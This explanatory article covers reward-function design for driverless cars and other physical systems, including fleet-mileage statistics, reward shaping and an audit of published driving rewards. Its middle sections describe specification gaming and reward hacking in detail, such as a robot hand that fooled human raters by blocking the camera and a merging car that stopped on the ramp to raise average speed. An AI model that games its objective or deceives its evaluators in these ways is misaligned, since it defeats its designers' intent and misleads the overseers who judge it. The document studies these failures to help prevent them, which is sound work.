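# Specifying reward functions for vehicles and other physical systems that cannot be tested by trial and error

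## Why the objective has to be right before the system runs

A reward function is a rule that scores each step an automated system takes. Engineers write the rule to define good performance, and a computer then searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Engineers have used this method for driving software, aircraft collision avoidance, walking robots and fusion experiments. The computer uses only the rule, so anything the designers cared about but left out has no effect on the search, and a wrong number in the rule leads to wrong behaviour. In a video game, designers can watch this happen, correct the rule and run the program again. They have much less opportunity to do this with a car or a fusion plant, because the misbehaviour may kill someone or wreck the machine.

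### The parts of an objective

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane on a two-way street. The car can wait for the van to leave, or it can cross the centre line and pass. Time runs in steps of a few seconds. In each step the van has a one-in-ten chance of driving off, after which the car carries on. Passing takes one step and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in a collision with oncoming traffic. The designers subtract 1 point for every step the car spends on this stretch of street and a larger number, *C*, for a collision.

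This is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision problem, with states (behind the van, past the van, crashed), actions (wait, pass), transition probabilities (the one in ten and the one in a thousand) and a reward, which can be negative, for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the car's rule for picking an action in each state. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) writes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* as *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The sum of these rewards over one trip is the return, *G*. The score of a policy, *J*, is the average return over all the trips that the policy could produce, and an optimiser is any procedure that searches for the policy with the highest *J*.

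A car that always waits spends ten steps behind the van on average, so its score is −10. A car that passes at once scores −1 − *C*/1000. If the designers set *C* at 1,000, passing scores −2 and the optimiser selects that policy. If they set *C* at 20,000, passing scores −21 and the car waits. The two policies score the same when *C* is 9,000. The choice of *C* therefore determines how much risk of a head-on collision the car takes to save nine steps of delay, whether or not the designers thought of it that way.

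An objective of this kind is a weighted sum, in which the designers multiply each concern by a weight and add the results. The van example has two concerns. Knox and colleagues list many more for real driving, including progress, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car, and each needs a measurement as well as a weight. Measurement introduces proxies, such as the number of steps spent on the street, which is easy to count and stands in for the vaguer aim that passengers arrive without needless delay. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, trace much of the difficulty to the fact that designers have to write down a simplified proxy for what they want, and good proxies become harder to find as tasks become more complex. The van example leaves out cyclists, so its objective would not penalize a car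 for passing within a hand's breadth of one.

None of this depends on machine learning, and a badly chosen *C* does the same damage in a hand-built controller as in a neural network. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more reward, would find the better policy after enough simulated trips. A motion planner would find it by scoring each possible path, and a person could find it with pencil and paper because the problem is so small. Control engineers usually speak of minimizing a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. Researchers who evolve programs by selection speak of fitness, and utility theorists speak of utility, though these terms differ slightly in use.

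### Correcting an objective by watching it fail

Designers usually get such numbers right by writing an objective, training or computing a policy, watching what it does and adjusting the objective. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design and found no formal account of it. Their impression is that designers judge the trained policies by eye and ask which part of the reward might have caused whatever looks wrong. The adjustment may be a new weight or reward shaping, which adds extra reward for behaviour that the designers expect to lead to success. It may also prevent a case of specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

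Trial and error works when bad behaviour appears while the designers are watching and does no lasting damage. Physical systems often meet neither condition. Every failure has real consequences, so designers can't let the system fail thousands of times, as a learning program may in a simulated game.

The worst failures are also rare. With *C* at 1,000, the car passes every van it meets. Engineers who watched a hundred of these manoeuvres would have a 90% chance of seeing no collision (0.999 to the power of 100 is 0.905), and the driving would look brisk and competent. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision, they would have to watch about 3,000, and they would discover the problem through a head-on crash. Rudner and Toner similarly distinguish crude errors, which usually become obvious well before deployment, from subtle ones that show only over a long time or at large scale.

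### How far a fleet must drive to prove itself

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without killing anyone to show that it was no worse than the American road-death record for 2013. That year there were 32,719 deaths, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles.

Write *F* for the chance of a death in any one mile, here 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and *R* = 1 − *F* for the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of getting through *n* miles is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. For a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers this chance falls as the miles add up, and at some distance it reaches 5%. A fleet that gets that far without a death has passed a test that an equally deadly fleet would fail 95 times in 100. With *C* now standing for the confidence level,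 0.95, the distance is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance is always about three times the average distance between failures, because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and ln(*R*) is very nearly −*F*. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleague Michael Wagner applied the same rule to New York's taxis. From seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, they calculated an average of 134 million miles between such crashes. A driverless fleet would have to cover 401 million miles without one.

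The figure of 275 million miles is a lower bound because it assumes the fleet has no failures. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far it must drive to have an 80% chance of showing that its failure rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, if that difference exists.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
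|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

For common failures, then, road testing does work as a check. The trouble lies in the deaths column.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. In October, the Chinese news outlet 观点新媒体 reported that the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, had put the total above 300 million (*Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

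That is more than 275 million, but the threshold holds only for a record without deaths. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The national death rate ignores fault, so a comparable count includes him. With one death, the requirement under Kalra and Paddock's general formula rises to about 435 million miles. The national benchmark is also a poor match because it covers every kind of road and vehicle, while Waymo has done most of its driving on the surface streets of a few cities. Waymo advises against comparison with a national average. It publishes results for injuries and airbag deployments but none for deaths alone, because it considers its mileage still too small.

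Software changes weaken the count further. The formula treats the chance of a death per mile as constant, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that this describes a finished vehicle in unchanging surroundings. Thoroughly retraining a component or moving the vehicle to another country changes that chance. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for cars whose safety a computer can verify, holds that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. That seems too strict for small changes. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which old miles keep some value because a simple safety subsystem stays the same from version to version and is mainly responsible for keeping the death rate down. But a fatal crash is the event most likely to force a large change, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles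 from Road Testing* (2019) notes that the redesign could make the data on earlier deaths obsolete.

Waymo's totals pool every software release. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet now adds roughly 50 million miles a quarter. Even if one release stayed in service for a whole quarter, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 58% chance of covering that distance without a death, so a quarter with no deaths would reveal very little about that release. Waymo accepts that its mileage record doesn't show whether a new release is safe, and judges each one through a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

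There is a fair objection to the whole calculation, which is that it treats the car as a sealed box with an odometer. In December 2025 a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that give some confidence before the first drive, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds. Zhao and colleagues put numbers on this. Their method starts from a confidence *θ*, held before road testing, that the fleet has reached some engineering goal, and then makes the most pessimistic assumptions that *θ* allows. For a record without deaths, their theorem comes down to

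confidence after *n* miles = *θ* / (*θ* + (1 − *θ*) · e^(−(*p* − *ε*)*n*)),

where *p* is the human death rate and *ε* the goal. Let the goal be a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Assessors who start at 50% then need about 273 million miles to reach 95%, almost exactly RAND's figure, and assessors who start at 90% need about 69 million. (The word "confidence" has changed its meaning here. RAND's 95% describes how hard the test would be for a bad fleet to pass, while this one is a probability that the fleet is good.) Good engineering can thus save three-quarters of the driving, but only if the assessors can justify the 90% from work done before the cars reach the road.

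### What engineers use instead

Simulation is the closest substitute for trial and error that does not endanger people. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million real ones. Simulated tests are reliable only if the simulated tyres, sensors and pedestrians behave like real ones and somebody has included the rare events that matter. When an optimiser trains inside the simulator, the best-scoring policy may also get its score from an error in the simulated physics.

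Logged data from real driving does not rely on simulated pedestrians, but it records only what happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, observe that when a car brakes and nothing goes wrong, the safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary. To find out, engineers must work out what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the answer depends on how they model other road users. A log may also record that a safety component failed without recording whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a real hazard. Salako and Muhammad show that such logs can support dangerously optimistic claims even when analysts try to interpret them cautiously.

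Test tracks let engineers stage hazards under real physics. They work well for a part such as a curtain airbag because, as Kalra and Paddock explain, engineers can define its working conditions and recreate them in a laboratory. A track test of a whole driverless car assumes that the staged scenes represent real streets, whose conditions nobody can define as precisely. Engineers can test a wider range of conditions by deliberately feeding the software corrupted inputs, such as stale sensor readings or a clock that jumps backwards. Koopman and Wagner report that this technique commonly finds defects that extensive field testing missed.

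In supervised operation, the car drives on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. This method depends on the person noticing problems in time, and on engineers being able to work out afterwards what the car would have done if the person had not taken over. Supervision reduces the harm from each failure, but it doesn't make rare failures appear more often in testing. Companies often publish how many miles their cars cover between takeovers, but Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in that number.

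In a formal proof, engineers write a requirement in mathematics or logic and show that no behaviour of the modelled system can break it, which covers rare events as fully as common ones. The result applies to the model and is only as good as the requirement. Engineers still mostly cannot produce such proofs for large neural networks, so Koopman and Wagner recommend assigning every safety requirement to a safety monitor, a separate, simpler component without machine learning that checks the main software and can shut it down. They add that the monitor's designers need to be clever in defining what "safe" means. The designers therefore still have to write an objective, but it is smaller and more manageable.

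### Three questions that look alike from outside

When a machine misbehaves, the fault may lie in the objective, the optimiser or the model of the world. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (what they write down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). The objective is at fault if the design specification differs from the ideal one. If the system's behaviour departs from the design specification, the cause can be a failure to optimise or a world that differs from the model, and these two causes need different repairs.

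Suppose the car pulls out around the van and hits an oncoming vehicle. Perhaps the designers set the collision penalty at 1,000 when, on reflection, they would have wanted 20,000. In that case, the car did what the wrong objective rewarded.

Or perhaps they did set the penalty at 20,000, but the learning program had practised only 500 passes in simulation. It would have had a 61% chance of meeting no collisions. If it met none, it would have scored passing at −1 and made the same choice however large the penalty was.

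Suppose a car is waiting behind a van, and its reward function sets the penalty for a collision at 5,000, a figure the designers would defend. Given its estimate of the collision risk, the optimiser correctly prefers passing, at −6, to waiting, at −10. But traffic on this street is faster than the model assumed, so the true chance of a collision is one in a hundred and the true score of passing is −51. If the engineers responded by raising the penalty to 20,000, the car would also wait behind vans on every street where the original estimate was correct.

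More simulated practice can expose a failure to optimise, and test tracks, logs and supervised driving can expose a wrong model. Checking whether the objective itself is right requires comparing it with what people want, and the tools for this are the least developed. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure how well a driving objective matches the interests of the people it affects, and found none.

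## Recorded cases of gamed objectives

Engineers who cannot measure how well an objective matches what people want can still study objectives that went wrong. The best-known collection of such cases is a public spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, started in April 2018. She merged several older lists and added a form so that anyone could submit a case. Each row describes the behaviour and names its original source, and many link to a video. The list began with 30 entries. Two years later, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reported around 60. A copy saved in April 2024 has 62, the most recent from 2021.

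Krakovna's list includes only specification gaming and leaves out solutions that are merely poor or surprising, but there is no objective way to draw the line, as Krakovna and colleagues accept. In one entry, researchers had deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the arm found a way to hit a box so that the gripper was forced open. This could count as a trick or as a clever solution, depending on why the researchers had disabled the gripper. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum with flipped Lego bricks at the gaming end and AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised human Go experts, at the clever end.

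Designers can use the list to check for specific mistakes, but not to estimate how often objectives fail. It doesn't count the objectives that worked, and people are more likely to submit a funny failure than a dull one. The evidence ranges from scientific papers to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner. Most entries come from games and simulators, where a failure wasted some computing time and was easy to see on a screen. Separate incident databases cover machines in service.

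### Bricks, hands and evolved creatures

In one entry, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. Stacking the brick raises that face, but so does turning the brick upside down, which is much easier, so the arm learned to turn it over. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reward should also have required the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. Both conditions are easy to leave out because people take them for granted when they picture a stack.

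Designers can avoid writing such conditions by asking people to judge the results. In another entry, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball using a reward model, a program that learns from human feedback to predict what people will approve of. The people giving feedback watched through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. In effect, the objective rewarded the appearance of a grasp from the camera's position and did not require contact with the ball. More feedback can correct this kind of error if somebody notices it.

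Several of the oldest entries come from experiments in evolving virtual creatures. Researchers generate bodies at random, score them in a physics simulator and breed from the highest scorers. The table lists two kinds of fault in these experiments alongside similar cases from other machines.

| Case | What earned a good score | What the search found | What was missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
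| Creatures bred for speed | High velocity | Very tall bodies that fall over | A requirement to keep moving |
| Creatures bred for jumping | Height of the block that began nearest the ground | A long pole that flips over | A requirement to leave the ground |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Speed, without pressing the bumper | Driving backwards | A bumper at the back |
| Line-following robot | Staying on the track | Reversing along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns | Reward for progress |
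| Creatures that twitch | High velocity | Twitching that builds up numerical errors | Accurate physics |
| Aircraft-landing program | Low forces in the simulator | Forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero | Arithmetic that can handle large numbers |

The tall creatures would fall over in the real world too, because their objective favours falling. The twitching creatures and the aircraft program depended on errors in a simulator. Krakovna and colleagues count both kinds of failure as misspecification, since they treat the training environment as part of the task specification. The difference matters to an engineer repairing the fault. A heavier penalty on force would not have helped the aircraft program, because the simulator calculated the force as zero.

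Each case suggests a check for a new objective. Designers can ask whether the machine could reach the scored position in another pose, whether a sensor used for the score covers only part of the machine, and whether the simulator's values stay in range when the search produces an extreme result. These checks take very little effort, but they cover only mistakes that somebody has already made and noticed.

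### The bicycle and the shaping theorem

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it to a goal. Rewarding only arrival would have taught the program little, since it would never arrive if it kept falling over. Reward shaping addresses this problem by adding rewards along the way. According to Krakovna's list, the program received a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in a physically stable loop.

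Suppose the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal and earns one point for each metre it moves closer, but loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 100 points. Looping from 100 metres away to 60 and back earns 40 points a lap, so three laps earn more than arriving. A bonus for arrival only increases the number of laps needed to exceed it. If the bicycle also lost one point for each metre it moved away, it would lose 40 points on the way out and each lap would earn nothing overall.

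Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For a step from state *s* to state *s′* the bonus is

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here *γ* (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: a point earned *t* steps from now is worth *γᵗ*. Over a trip of *T* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

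[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = *γᵀ*Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀).

All the terms between the first and last cancel. The first, Φ(*s*₀), depends only on where the trip starts. The last is zero if the designer sets Φ to zero in every state that ends a trip. On an endless trip, it approaches zero as long as *γ* is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't change which policy is best.

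If Φ is the negative of the bicycle's distance to the goal and starts at −100, the discounted bonuses total 100 points whether the bicycle rides straight to the goal, circles forever or falls over. Only the original reward for arriving distinguishes these outcomes. The bonus can still speed up learning because it gives the program information at every step.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward, other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless the designer knows more about the decision problem. They traced several well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that were not potential-based. Krakovna's list includes a soccer robot that earned a bonus for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible. With a potential-based bonus, the robot would have lost as much by moving off the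 ball as it gained by touching it.

Under the theorem, the best policy for the original reward remains the best after a potential-based bonus is added, even if that policy is a bad one. Adding such a bonus to the Lego reward would have left flipping the brick as attractive as before. The theorem also applies only to the best possible policy, which a program with limited training may never reach. Shaping is nevertheless common well beyond toy problems, and Knox and colleagues found it in published rewards for driving.

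### When a proxy can be gamed

Where the original reward is itself a proxy, a designer would like to know whether it is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal test. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, *π* and *π′*, for which

*J*_proxy(*π*) > *J*_proxy(*π′*) and *J*_intended(*π*) < *J*_intended(*π′*).

The proxy and the intended objective rank the two policies in opposite orders. For example, when the car is behind the delivery van, passing scores higher than waiting with a collision penalty of 1,000, but lower with the intended penalty of 20,000.

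A proxy can omit some details without becoming hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will clean the attic rather than both other rooms, and the owner loses a point. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner. Roughly, designers can omit details whose combined value is no greater than that of any single detail they keep.

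This safety disappears once the robot may act at random. If one policy cleans the attic with probability one half and another always cleans the kitchen, the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives them 0.5 and 0 points, while the owner would give them 0.5 and 1, so the proxy and the owner rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the intended objective does, or if either the proxy or the objective gives every policy the same score. Looking only at policies that score well on the proxy does not remove the problem.

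Almost every driving objective fails this standard, because a single weight slightly out of proportion is enough. The test covers only whether a harmful reversal exists anywhere, not how bad it is or whether an optimiser would find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. It rules out any general guarantee for proxies but doesn't help a designer choose between two imperfect ones.

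### More capable optimisers

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine proxies for the intended objectives of four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a COVID outbreak, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. Some proxies gave part of the objective the wrong weight, some measured it by the wrong quantity, and one measured it over too small an area. They trained programs of different capability, mainly by varying the size of their neural networks, and scored them on both the proxy and the intended objective.

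In five of the nine cases, more capable programs had higher proxy scores but lower intended scores. In four of those five, the intended score fell suddenly at a certain level of capability, as the program switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the other four cases, greater capability did not lower the intended score. The researchers chose the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often engineers get objectives wrong.

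In one traffic task, a program controlled a car joining a highway full of simulated human drivers. The intended objective was short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy used average speed in place of commuting time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the other cars didn't slow down, which raised the average speed. For example, if all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second when the car merges, and the other 19 travel at 25 when it stops, then stopping raises the average from 20 to 23.75, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

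Testing a weaker version of a system first can miss this problem. An engineer who tried the proxy with a small network would have seen sensible merging. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On the merging task with average speed as the proxy, their three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

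In the insulin task, a program chose doses every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk from dangerous glucose levels. The intended objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger network reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and its treatment cost more overall. At those prices, the extra insulin must have prevented fewer than one visit per 4,200 units or so. Many patients would still choose the safer treatment. The result counts as gaming only because the researchers stipulated cost as the intended objective, so it is weaker evidence than the stopped car.

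### Proxies that work only for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed the roles in the insulin task, making cost the proxy and the patient's health the intended objective. They also proposed a less demanding definition of reward hacking than Skalse and colleagues did. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the intended objective in familiar behaviour. For example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers. They therefore start from a base policy, such as a model of human driving, and require only that the two rewards have a positive correlation, *r*, in the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the intended objective than the base policy.

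The definition suggests a remedy, which is to stop the optimiser from straying far from situations in which the correlation holds. Laidlaw and colleagues maximize

*J*_proxy(*π*) − *λ*√*χ*², with *λ* = *σ*√(1 − *r*²),

where *σ* is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy. The quantity *χ*² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. It is the average, over the new policy's time, of the ratio between its frequency and the base policy's, minus one. If a car spent 10% of its time stopped on a ramp and human drivers spent 0.01% of theirs there, the ratio would be 1,000 and this behaviour alone would add about 100 to *χ*². A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty.

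The table gives each policy's score on the intended objective, in thousands, as the median of five training runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Optimised for the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for choosing different actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for different situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
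| Optimised for the intended objective | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Optimising the traffic proxy alone gave a result about 25 times worse than the base policy's. In the insulin task, a penalty on actions alone did not help, because a program that gives slightly too little insulin at every step looks almost normal while the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range.

These results are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified by looking at the intended score. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a designer who doesn't know the intended reward can't do this. They also found that policies trained with this method still entered situations that the base policy never visited, partly because the network that estimates the difference between the policies had too little training.

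Liu and colleagues' own method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst-case reward function among all those that have correlation *r* with the proxy. A variant assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the gap between cars, and shows the designer which weights would hurt the policy most. Both methods had better worst-case scores than the earlier one, but the variant lost part of its advantage when the intended reward included a feature missing from its list. Liu and colleagues still have to choose *r* without a principled way of estimating it. The correlation also provides no information about situations the base policy never reaches, so neither method can distinguish a harmful new manoeuvre from a useful one.

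### A car that left the road

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained simulated cars to overtake on a highway and to turn left across traffic at junctions without lights. In early trials, they followed the common practice of setting a higher penalty for collisions than for breaking traffic rules. The cars tended to drive off the road and take the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid collisions. The problem was worst where avoiding a crash required a series of well-timed actions.

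Suppose a reward function deducts 10 points for a collision and 2 for leaving the road. A car that collides in 40% of its attempted turns loses an average of 4 points per attempt, so leaving the road scores better until its collision rate falls below 20%. But a car that always leaves the road gets no practice at turning, so its collision rate doesn't fall.

Li and colleagues settled on the same penalty, 10, for collisions, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side and leaving the planned route. They also tried a form of shaping, with penalties based on the time remaining before a possible collision. This sped up early learning but led to worse driving in the end. They give no figures for the discarded designs, so the size of the effect is unknown. With equal penalties, their best method had 12 collisions and 2 departures from the road in 2,000 test runs at the intersection. In the overtaking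 task it had 99 collisions, which they attribute to the simulator's other cars changing lanes instantly and without signalling.

Equal penalties worked better in training, but the original ones were closer to what people want, since few people would say that running onto the verge is as bad as hitting another car. When those are the only two options, a car trained on equal penalties scores no better for running onto the verge.

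## An audit of nineteen published driving rewards

The researchers whose simulated cars drove off the road found the fault by watching the cars, then changed the penalties. Knox and colleagues wanted to find such faults earlier, by reading a reward function and doing some arithmetic. Their audit, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, covers 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included every paper on the subject that they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning venues, 13 in all, and added six from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. They studied ten of the 19 closely and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers.

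The audit used eight checks. Failing any of the first five shows a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for driving technique instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| 2. Preference order | A worse drive outscores a better one | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
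| 4. Learnable loophole | A trained car's bad habit earns points | One case, which its designers had noticed |
| 5. Missing concern | Something people care about has no effect on the score | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward until the trained car drove well | All 8 teams that answered |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

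Most of the checks need only the written reward. The fourth starts from a trained policy's behaviour, and the seventh requires asking the designers how they worked. The audit covers published research, so it gives no direct evidence about the objectives that companies keep private.

### A crash against a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues chose two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. Either the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, or it stays parked. They added up the points for each outcome, and for a successful trip, under nine of the ten rewards. They left out the tenth because a collision appeared to be impossible in that task. Where a paper gave no route length, they usually assumed one kilometre.

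| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, reward published with the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, starting from human demonstrations | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
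| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

In the first seven rows, the crash gets a higher score than the parked car. Excluding the racing game, which nobody expects to meet road-safety standards, six of the remaining eight rewards still fail.

The usual cause is that the car earns points all along the route and the collision penalty is small by comparison. Under the CARLA reward, the car earns one point per metre, and total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points, which it earns back by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. In the second row, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 100 points. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour earns 60 points every tenth of a second, so it earns back the penalty in less than two tenths of a second.

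No driving policy is free of risk, and the scores determine how much risk is worth taking. Arriving scores best in every row, but this would rule out crashes only if the optimiser could find a crash-free policy. Under the CARLA reward, a car that crashes mainly loses the points it had yet to earn, and fewer of these remain as it nears its destination. A crash ten metres from the end loses the car about 12 points out of 1,003.

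### From points to kilometres per collision

A reward can rank the three outcomes correctly and still allow too much risk. In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% averages 4 points per trip, which is better than staying parked, though few people would accept that risk.

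The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Let *p* be the probability of arriving, and suppose that every other trip ends in a crash halfway. The two options are equal when

*G*(parked) = *p* · *G*(arrive) + (1 − *p*) · *G*(crash).

Solving for *p* gives the indifference point:

*p* = (*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)) / (*G*(arrive) − *G*(crash)).

The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for completing the turn. A successful turn lasts about four seconds, or 20 steps, and scores 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1. A car that never moves scores −1 by the 20-second time limit. The indifference point is therefore a success rate of (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, so a car could crash on about one turn in six and still score as well, on average, as one that never moved.

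To compare this with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted it to distance. For every crash there are *p*/(1 − *p*) successful trips, and the crashed trip covers half the route, so

distance per collision = (*p*/(1 − *p*) + 0.5) × route length.

For the intersection this is (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or 0.11 km. The crowd reward has a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed, and its indifference point is 0.962, which on a 40-metre route corresponds to one collision every 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as the score for a crash in this task, but their formula gives about −2,342, which also matches their indifference point.) The other seven rewards have no indifference point, because even a car that crashed on every trip would outscore a parked one.

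The crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, would still favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues estimated the drunk driver's crash rate by multiplying the age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37 to account for the alcohol.

The comparison is rough because simulators may count scrapes that nobody would report to the police, a kilometre of nothing but intersections or crowds is more dangerous than an ordinary kilometre, and the route lengths are partly guesses. But together these errors would have to amount to a factor of 2,000 to make even the strictest reward acceptable.

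### Why designers keep the penalty small

A practical reason for lenient penalties is that a severe one can keep a car from learning to drive. Suppose that arriving earns 10 points, staying parked earns none, and the designers will tolerate one crash in 100,000 trips. The collision penalty then has to be about a million points. A beginner that crashes on half its trips would average about −500,000 points and would do much better by never moving. It would then get no practice, like the cars that learned to leave the road.

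Knox and colleagues reply that designers should solve this problem through the training method, not by changing what counts as good driving. Designers can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the example, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the penalty is below 10(1 − *q*)/*q*, where *q* is the share of trips that end in a crash. That limit is 10 points when the car crashes on half its trips, 90 on a tenth and 990 on a hundredth. A fixed penalty low enough for early training would therefore be far too low for the finished car.

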